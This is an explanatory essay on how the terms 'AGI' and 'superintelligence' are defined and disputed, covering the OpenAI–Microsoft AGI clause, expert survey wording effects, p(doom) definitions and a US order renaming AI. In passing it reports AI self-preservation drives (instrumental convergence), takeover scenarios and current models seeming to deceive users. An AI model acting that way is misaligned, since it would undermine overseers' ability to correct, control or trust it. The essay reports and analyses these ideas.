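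5. *Sort what remains.* Anyone can check the claim about accountants when the time comes. Other disagreements concern what to value. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term "AGI" early, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Someone could accept every fact he gives about training and reply that only the finished system's abilities matter.

The method's second step requires some cooperation from the people in the dispute. Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society notes, so nobody can tell which of Walsh's claims they would reject.

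Experts who define AGI differently can disagree about whether a system qualifies, however capable it is. Their disagreement therefore does not show that AGI has yet to arrive. 虎嗅网 contends that it does, on the grounds that experts would stop arguing if AGI had arrived.

### Arguing over how to use the word

Suppose an AI company has promised to commission an outside safety review before it releases AGI. Two directors accept all the same test results for a new model, and each knows what the other means by "AGI", but one insists that the model is AGI and the other insists that it isn't. They agree on the facts about the model but disagree about whether to hold the review.

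The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call such an argument a *metalinguistic negotiation*. The parties use a word to argue for a view about how people should use it. One of their examples is a dispute over whether waterboarding is torture. If the two speakers follow different legal definitions, each may be right by their own, but they still have a serious disagreement because laws and moral rules on treating prisoners depend on what counts as "torture". Plunkett and Sundell add that speakers may not realise they are negotiating, and may believe they are arguing only about the facts.

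Johnson criticizes the charter by asking why economic value should define the threshold for general intelligence. More test results for Astra would not answer her question, because she is asking which abilities should count as general intelligence. If paid work sets the threshold, researchers will have less reason to measure ethical judgement or care.

Forrester tells clients to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model", and says this should change what their next planning meeting is about. The new label might help if managers had ignored Astra's abilities, but a list of tasks Astra can now do would help them more.

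Some disputes over words don't have serious stakes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so Huang's announcement may have been partly promotional. One way to tell whether a dispute matters is to ask what anyone would do differently if the other side won. If neither side can think of anything, they can drop the dispute. The two directors' disagreement does have a practical consequence, since one of them would order a review.

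### The clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft agreement

For several years, a very large amount of money depended on the word "AGI". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The provision dates to Microsoft's 2019 investment, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". It gave OpenAI a financial interest in AGI coming early and Microsoft an interest in it coming late.

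The charter's definition was too vague to settle a disagreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. In December 2024, *The Information* reported that under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In Carnap's terms, this definition is far more exact than the charter's but has almost no similarity to what people mean by AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also generate billions. A system as capable as any human could fail the test if competition kept its price low. The definition made some sense in a contract about dividing profits, but it would be useless for deciding when workers need retraining.

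In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could no longer trigger the contract's AGI clause by its own announcement, but the panel would have faced the same dispute over what AGI meant, with both companies' money at stake.

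The clause ended in April 2026, when the companies replaced its contested threshold with dates. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with it through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concludes from the quoted phrase that the clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it has ended.

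Brockman announced the "AGI era" a little over four months later. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of an idea about OpenAI's mission, according to 虎嗅网. The announcement had no contractual consequences, which makes it weaker evidence than a declaration that a panel would have checked. None of this shows that the clause had kept him quiet before, since Astra did not exist then.

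### Is AGI essentially contested?

People may never agree on some concepts, however carefully they define them. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that people can keep disputing what counts as art or democracy, with good arguments on every side but none that will settle the matter. He gave seven conditions for such a concept.

AGI meets the first five conditions fairly well. The concept must credit something with a valued achievement, which "AGI" usually does, although many people would regard the achievement as a disaster. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently. Hendrycks's ten abilities fit this description, since someone could reasonably give memory three times the weight of speed. The standards must also be open to change in ways nobody can predict. Before launching its latest games, ARC Prize expected efficiency to keep separating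 humans from AI, but Astra then used fewer actions than people did. Finally, each side must know that others dispute its use of the word, as everyone in this debate does.

The last two conditions are meant to separate a contested concept from a merely confused one. All sides must accept the authority of an original example, and their competition must plausibly help preserve or develop what made it valuable. The human mind is the obvious candidate, and Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing case of general intelligence. But Ben Goertzel, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". The evidence on competition is also mixed, since arguments about AGI have produced better tests but also a definition based on profit.

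AGI is therefore a partial fit. Even a perfect fit would only be a reason not to expect everyone to adopt the same definition.

### Whether to drop AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop organising their work around AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, including an illusion of consensus.

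1. A research field needs goals specific enough for people to tell whether they are getting closer.
2. AGI is not specific enough, because people use the word for incompatible things.
3. Sharing the word makes them think they agree when they don't.
4. A single prestigious goal draws money and attention away from other worthwhile goals, and shuts out people who would have chosen differently.
5. So researchers should pursue several specific goals instead.

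The first premise is doubtful, because a vague goal can keep unfashionable work going. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. The term AGI gave those who wanted to try a shared name for their goal.

Melanie Mitchell writes in *Debates on the Nature of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) that many scientists who study human and animal minds doubt that intelligence is a single general capacity. Psychologists disagree about this. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many attribute this to a single underlying factor. Critics such as Gary Lupyan reply in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that such tests capture current cultural values and conditions. Hendrycks's score is specific enough to serve as a goal, but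 choosing it would mean choosing one definition of AGI over the others.

The forecasts by Legg and Hassabis support the third premise, at least for listeners who don't ask what each man means by the term. The fourth premise is the hardest to test because nobody knows where the money would have gone without the term.

Defenders of the term "AGI" can answer that governments need a shared marker even if researchers don't. Some policies, such as those on employment and education, depend on how broad AI's abilities become, and "AGI" is a short name for that breadth. Forecasts that cluster within a few years can be useful to a ministry even if their definitions differ, and surveys of experts can define the term in the question. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to improve the marker by listing the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. Google DeepMind's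 levels of AGI are a compromise, because planners can prepare for each level without agreeing on which one counts as AGI.

However, AGI is a poor marker for particular dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues define "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" separately because either could arrive before or after AGI. Astra, for example, was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI made that judgement before the release, and two weeks later Legg still called it premature to declare AGI, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. A government that waited for experts to agree on AGI before preparing for such attacks would have started too late.

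## How wording changes experts' forecasts and risk estimates

A survey can avoid some of the confusion over "AGI" by including a definition with the question. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers this way since 2016, but two definitions that look almost equivalent still produced forecasts about seventy years apart.

### Tasks and occupations

In October 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI research venues to take a survey, and 2,778 of them (15%) did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One group forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do the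 same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

| Survey | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Even odds of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
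| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's three pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are therefore not the median of the researchers' answers. The gap is much smaller at 10%, which the 2023 average curves reached in 2027 and 2037.

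An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job that way. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers predicted it would come decades later. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. The word "occupation" may have made researchers think of physical work, or of how slowly employers replace staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. A job is also arguably more than its list of tasks, since a surgeon, for example, has to notice what needs doing.

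The order of the questions may also matter. Before forecasting full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Respondents who have just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date. AI Impacts could test this by dropping the occupation questions for half the respondents.

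Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference in wording could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all seventy years only if researchers expected a great deal of disruption.

Question format also had a large effect. Half the respondents were given probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half were given years and supplied the probabilities. Forecasts put even odds of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away in the fixed-probability format and 34 years away in the fixed-year format. This difference is closer to pure equivalence framing than the gap between tasks and occupations is, since both formats measure the same belief. Format alone cannot explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because AI Impacts used both formats for both definitions and weighted them equally, but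 it may have affected the gap's size. The fixed years usually went no further than 50 years ahead, so for people who answered in that format, a date like 2116 is extrapolated from a fitted curve.

The survey format affected forecasts more than a year of news did. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came before and after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A journalist who compared two surveys with different formats could therefore mistake the effect of the format for a change in experts' opinions.

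Changing the threshold doesn't always change the forecast date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey with a lower threshold, which only required machines to beat the median paid worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks. The median answer was 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts found for "every task" in 2016 and 2022. The samples differed, but respondents may also have paid little attention to the definition and forecast their own idea of human-level AI.

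In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary than either date alone, but it doesn't show which question people understood better.

The 2023 respondents gave AI even odds of solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics within 27 years, but an OpenAI model produced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026, so it is not yet possible to say whether the gap has narrowed.

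### Three versions of the extinction question

The 2023 survey also asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question.

| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
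| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes a narrower event than the first, because AI could also cause extinction in other ways, such as by helping someone design a weapon. Extinction through loss of control therefore cannot be more likely than extinction through AI of any kind. Yet the second version received higher estimates in 2023, as it had in 2022 (a mean of 20.5% against 15.7%). If the wording made no difference, a gap as large as the one in 2023 would occur less than one time in a hundred. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to picture.

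The effect is small (about d = 0.13). It looks larger in the medians because people favour round numbers, so a slight shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

A fourth question, which nearly all respondents also answered, produced a bigger difference. They divided 100% among possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This last category is broader than extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumed that the technology would exist, so the estimates should have been at least as high as for the other three. The mean was only 9%, although the median was again 5%. Respondents may have assigned less probability to bad outcomes because they also had to assign some to good ones.

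AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, since no version of the question produced a lower median. That is a reasonable summary of what researchers write when asked for a number. The survey can't show how much of the 5% is literal extinction, because every version combined extinction with other outcomes. AI Impacts admits this, suspects that extinction's share is low, and warns that a headline about "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

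Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that survey questions about extinction promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. When researchers at University College London instead asked AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, only about 3% of 3,718 answers named existential risk, according to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. The two surveys are compatible because the open question covered only researchers' greatest worry. A researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

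The way a survey asks for a number can matter far more than the choice between "AI advances" and "inability to control". In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, some college graduates first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered as "1 in X". Their estimates of AI extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Nobody has shown which format is more accurate, though AI Impacts has responded that only one study has found this effect, and that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%.

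Small edits to a question also make it hard to compare groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at an event at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. The organisers adapted the AI Impacts question by adding a remark about AI development being "unimpeded" and offering ranges instead of a blank space. The audience had also chosen to attend, and the event took place more than two years after the original survey. Any of these factors could explain part of the difference.

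### Knowing the term and accepting the argument

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have their own technical vocabulary. *Instrumental convergence*, for example, is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew such terms and what they believed about risk.

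Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. With a sample this small, the true correlation could be close to zero. The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", where 15% of those who knew the term thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

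Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. People's views on risk could also affect whether they know the research, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who learn these terms for their work and may have chosen that work because they were worried. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to.

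Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is also different from believing what it describes. About half the experts (51%) agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Since 63% barely knew the term, at least 14% must have accepted something close to the idea while barely knowing the term. Among those who did know it, 29% still expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own.

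An experiment could separate the two by teaching people the arguments and seeing whether they change their minds. Field tried this by randomly assigning experts to read one of four passages, three of which were warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people got beyond this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so comparing passages could reliably detect only very large effects.

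The AI Impacts survey gives another reason to doubt that familiarity explains much of the disagreement. Among researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median answer to the extinction questions was 5%, the same as among everyone else.

### Forecasts with fixed criteria

Forecasting tournaments try to prevent disputes over wording by stating in advance what would make an answer correct. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which every month puts questions about AI to more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records) and about 1,400 members of the public.

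The panel's early results show that a summary can misstate what a carefully worded question asked. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI writing prizewinning novels and finding cures for cancer. The panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. A panelist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose it would answer 23%, while seeing no chance that most of the panel will. Critics pointed this out and the institute corrected the report. The criterion for judging the forecasts is fixed, but it depends on what several hundred people will think "rapid" means in 2030.

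Repeating a question in the same words makes changes in panelists' answers easier to interpret, because rewording cannot be the cause. For example, in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported its panel's first new answers to a question the Institute had asked in summer 2025.

Even with fixed criteria, though, the panel's experts still disagree widely about how fast AI will advance and how large its effects will be. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, also found that 91% of the company's staff but only 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The milestone leaves some room for interpretation, but probably not enough to explain a 52-point gap.

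In the same survey, more than half of the staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers think this about their own jobs. This comparison is less informative because respondents are forecasting for different jobs, so a programmer and a roofer could give different answers and both be right.

### What "doom" covers

Experts often sum up their view of AI risk as *p(doom)*, their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Philosophers usually define an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. People can disagree about whether a comfortable life under the permanent control of machines would count as destroying that potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of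 civilisation.

Suppose two experts hold the same beliefs about four outcomes, only one of which can happen. The first counts only extinction as doom, while the second counts any permanent catastrophe.

| Outcome | Probability, according to both | First expert's "doom" | Second expert's "doom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| People survive but permanently lose control of their future | 9% | – | 9% |
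| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | 6% | – | 6% |
| None of these | 80% | – | – |
| Reported p(doom) | | 5% | 20% |

A newspaper would probably call the second expert four times as pessimistic as the first, although both assign the same probability to every outcome. Readers could also miss a real disagreement. If a third expert gave extinction alone a 20% chance, the second and third would report the same p(doom), although the third would consider extinction four times as likely.

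In 2023, the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave risk estimates ranging from 11% to 46%, depending on how the bad outcome was defined. According to *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, he gave an 11% chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover, and a 20% chance that most humans die from any cause within ten years of powerful AI. He put the chance of a takeover, whether or not people die, at 22%. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in some way at 46%, made up of the 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths without a takeover and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Christiano at about 50%, which fits only the broadest of these definitions.

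The blog post *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* makes a similar distinction. It gives a p(doom) of 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. It adds perhaps 8% for people using AI to cause the same outcomes, so a definition that included both would roughly quadruple the figure.

A risk estimate also depends on what the forecaster assumes people will do. Christiano gave a 15% chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build, but thought it would be around 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. Someone asking how dangerous the technology is may want the 50% figure, while someone planning for retirement needs the 15% figure.

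News reports often drop these details. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI will kill all humans at more than 10%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included the ten-year time limit in its headline, but CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left it out. A day later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". In Christiano's 2023 estimates, most people died in only half of the takeover scenarios, weighted by probability, so a warning about loss of control is not necessarily a warning about extinction.

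Asking for a separate probability for each outcome, with a date and an assumption about precautions, would remove this confusion, but some experts would still disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at 0% and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at close to 100%, and no definition of "doom" could reconcile those estimates.

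## "Superintelligence" and the US order to rename AI

Experts who think AI could cause extinction often have in mind a *superintelligence*, which in the older technical sense is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Nobody has built such a system. Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used almost the same term, "Super Intelligence" (SI), for everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence, including software such as spam filters. A safety researcher and a federal official can now use words that sound identical to refer to very different systems.

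### From ultraintelligent machines to "personal superintelligence"

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described superintelligence under another name, the "ultraintelligent machine". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

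The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence". His 2014 book of that name defines it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program doesn't qualify, because it is good at only one thing. The definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of, so it could also cover people with greatly enhanced brains.

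Companies have since used the word more loosely. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025, and a month later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their own goals. A machine can hardly be a personal assistant unless it does what its user asks, so the phrase presupposes the control that Good had treated as a condition that might not be met. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", with medicine among its uses. A system that outperformed doctors only at diagnosis would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, just as a chess program is not.

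The older sense of "superintelligence" is still in use, even at Meta. Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, warned in late 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, *Newsweek*).

Opponents use the older sense too. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which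 is close to Bostrom's meaning.

### How "artificial" became "super"

President Donald Trump complained about the word "artificial" more than a year before he replaced it. At the launch of his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said that he couldn't stand the name and that the technology was "pure genius" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). That December he suggested "supreme intelligence".

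On 19 September 2026, Trump opened a poll on his social network, Truth Social, with three options: "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". He moved to correct it the next day, after some of his religious followers objected to "supreme", according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026). In a later vote between two options, "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc places this vote after Trump's speech to the United Nations on 22 September, but it may well have come first, since Trump was already revising the poll two days before the speech.

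In the speech, Trump announced that all US documents would use "super" from then on. He added that the world would now find out whether he had any power. A State Department official told American diplomats to replace "artificial intelligence" in all their documents and positions. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used the new name at the UN Security Council the next day.

Trump made the change official on 29 September by signing Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The same day, leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026). On 8 October, Trump declared that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump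 within the White House* (2026) noted that the White House itself was still using the term.

### What Executive Order 14434 covers

Trump's order requires executive departments and agencies, as far as the law allows, to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, and to "not acknowledge" the older terms. It does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The order does not bind companies, states, courts or Congress.

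The order uses "Super Intelligence" for the same systems that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code already defines as "artificial intelligence". The definition, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by humans by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. Such a system takes in information, automatically turns it into a model, and uses the model to work out options.

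The bank's loan program does all of this. It takes in applications, runs them through a model built from past loans, and decides which to refuse. If a federal agency ran the same program, its staff would now have to call it Super Intelligence, although it would be no more capable than it was in August.

The order therefore changes almost nothing but the name, which is rare outside a laboratory. That may change, because Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of SI for legislation and any changes to the existing definition of AI. No draft appears to have become public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the borrowed definition, though Kratsios could have submitted one privately.

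The draft could matter far more than the renaming. If Kratsios defined "Super Intelligence" to cover only the most capable systems, and Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term throughout federal law, the bank's program would fall outside rules that now apply to it. A definition as broad as the current one would keep the program covered, but "Super Intelligence" would then include ordinary software.

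### Is "super" more accurate?

Trump objects that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The complaint is reasonable, and Herbert Simon had noticed the same effect. According to Stanciuc, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order adds that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking.

Even if "artificial" is a poor label, "super" needs its own justification. The order's main argument for the new name is that today's technologies far exceed what people envisioned when "artificial intelligence" first came into use, and that frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. The first claim is doubtful, because the 1955 Dartmouth proposal conjectured that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence, and in 1965 Good imagined machines that surpassed people at all of them.

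The argument also concerns only the most advanced systems, while the new name applies to all AI. Someone could accept its claims about frontier models and still conclude that "Super Intelligence" is the wrong name for a program that sorts email. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, told AFP (republished by eNCA) that "super intelligence" means going beyond human intelligence, not just simulating it. Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art.

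Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to keep the older sense of "superintelligence". He predicted that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models that had reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence. He and Trump know what the other means by the term, so their disagreement is a metalinguistic negotiation over whether the term should name a whole technology or a threshold within it.

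Trump's own slogan, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins", seems to depend on the threshold. The United States and China have both had software that fits the statutory definition for decades, so nobody can still win a race to build it. The slogan makes more sense if some future system would give its first owner a lasting advantage, or if "winning" means having the best AI industry.

The White House also has a political motive. Lawler reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear public hostility to AI and data centres will slow the technology down. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, agrees that the White House is worried about this, but doubts that a name that mischaracterises the technology will change people's minds.

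### What would a ban on superintelligence prohibit?

In December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a bill to do both, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes its terms. The bill has its own definition of superintelligence, so Trump's order doesn't change what it would prohibit, but people who hear only "ban superintelligence" have to decide for themselves what the word means.

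| Whose meaning? | The bank's loan program | A leading chatbot of 2026 | A future AI far better than anyone in almost every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| The 2025 statement's | Allowed | Allowed | Banned until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| The order's | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| The Sanders–Casar bill's | Allowed | Possibly banned | Banned |

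"Superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense and in the statement's covers almost the same AI systems. The main difference in the table comes from the conditions the statement attaches to its ban. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the bill's ban as permanent, so a supporter of the statement could consistently oppose the bill. Read literally, a ban on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would also cover people with sufficiently enhanced brains, who are not the subject of the statement.

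Under the order's meaning, a ban would prohibit chatbots, spam filters, route planners and much medical software. Hardly anyone wants that, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not even pause all AI systems. A lawyer could also argue, though weakly, that the order's meaning excludes an actual superintelligence that sets its own objectives, because the statutory definition mentions objectives set by humans. The definition only requires that a system *can* work towards human objectives, and such a machine presumably could.

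The bill covers more than Bostrom's definition in two ways. It applies to AI that either exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. A system that could design a lethal virus but do little else might meet only the second test. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Critics already point to cases in which current models seemed to deceive users, so this ban could apply to products now on sale, depending on how the final text defines deception.

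The same ambiguity affects diplomacy. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue, with a channel for AI incidents.

- In Bostrom's sense, the two governments would be discussing machines that neither has built. They might talk about limits on training, or about how each could check that the other was not close to building one.
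- In the statement's sense, the machines would be the same, but the natural question would be whether to prohibit them and who would decide when to lift the ban.
- In the order's sense, any AI could be on the agenda, including weapons, chatbots and bank software.

The incident channel suggests that the governments were using "superintelligence" in the order's sense, or something close to it. If the channel covered only superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, neither side would have anything to report. Sanders had urged Trump to discuss a ban on superintelligence with Xi. A reader who knew this and saw a headline about the dialogue could easily conclude that the two presidents had taken up his proposal, when they may only have agreed to talk about AI.

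### Who has adopted the new name

Federal agencies began using "Super Intelligence" quickly but inconsistently. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, announced that it was updating its communications. The administration has set up a Super Intelligence Task Force. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the term has also reached the Pentagon, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate.

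Giella found that officials were mostly complying by early December, though both names appeared on the websites of major agencies. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, its initiative to secure the AI supply chain, describes the agreement as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

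On 30 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever the federal government calls it.

Some companies have adopted the term, at least in front of the president. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called data centres "super intelligence factories" and promised to get better at using the term after he said "AI" at the White House. Zuckerberg used the term on an earnings call in October, but he had been talking about superintelligence for more than a year, so this is weaker evidence of the order's influence. Several company representatives told Lawler that they planned to say "SI" to the government. Others did not expect the term to spread much further.

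*Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reports that American Google searches for the new name had tripled by 13 October. *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* (Charles, 2026) reports that in late November the CNN analyst Harry Enten found that "artificial intelligence" was still the more popular search in every state. These findings are compatible, because searches for a rare phrase can triple and still be rare. Many of the extra searches may also have come from people who wanted to know what Trump was talking about, rather than from people who had adopted his word.

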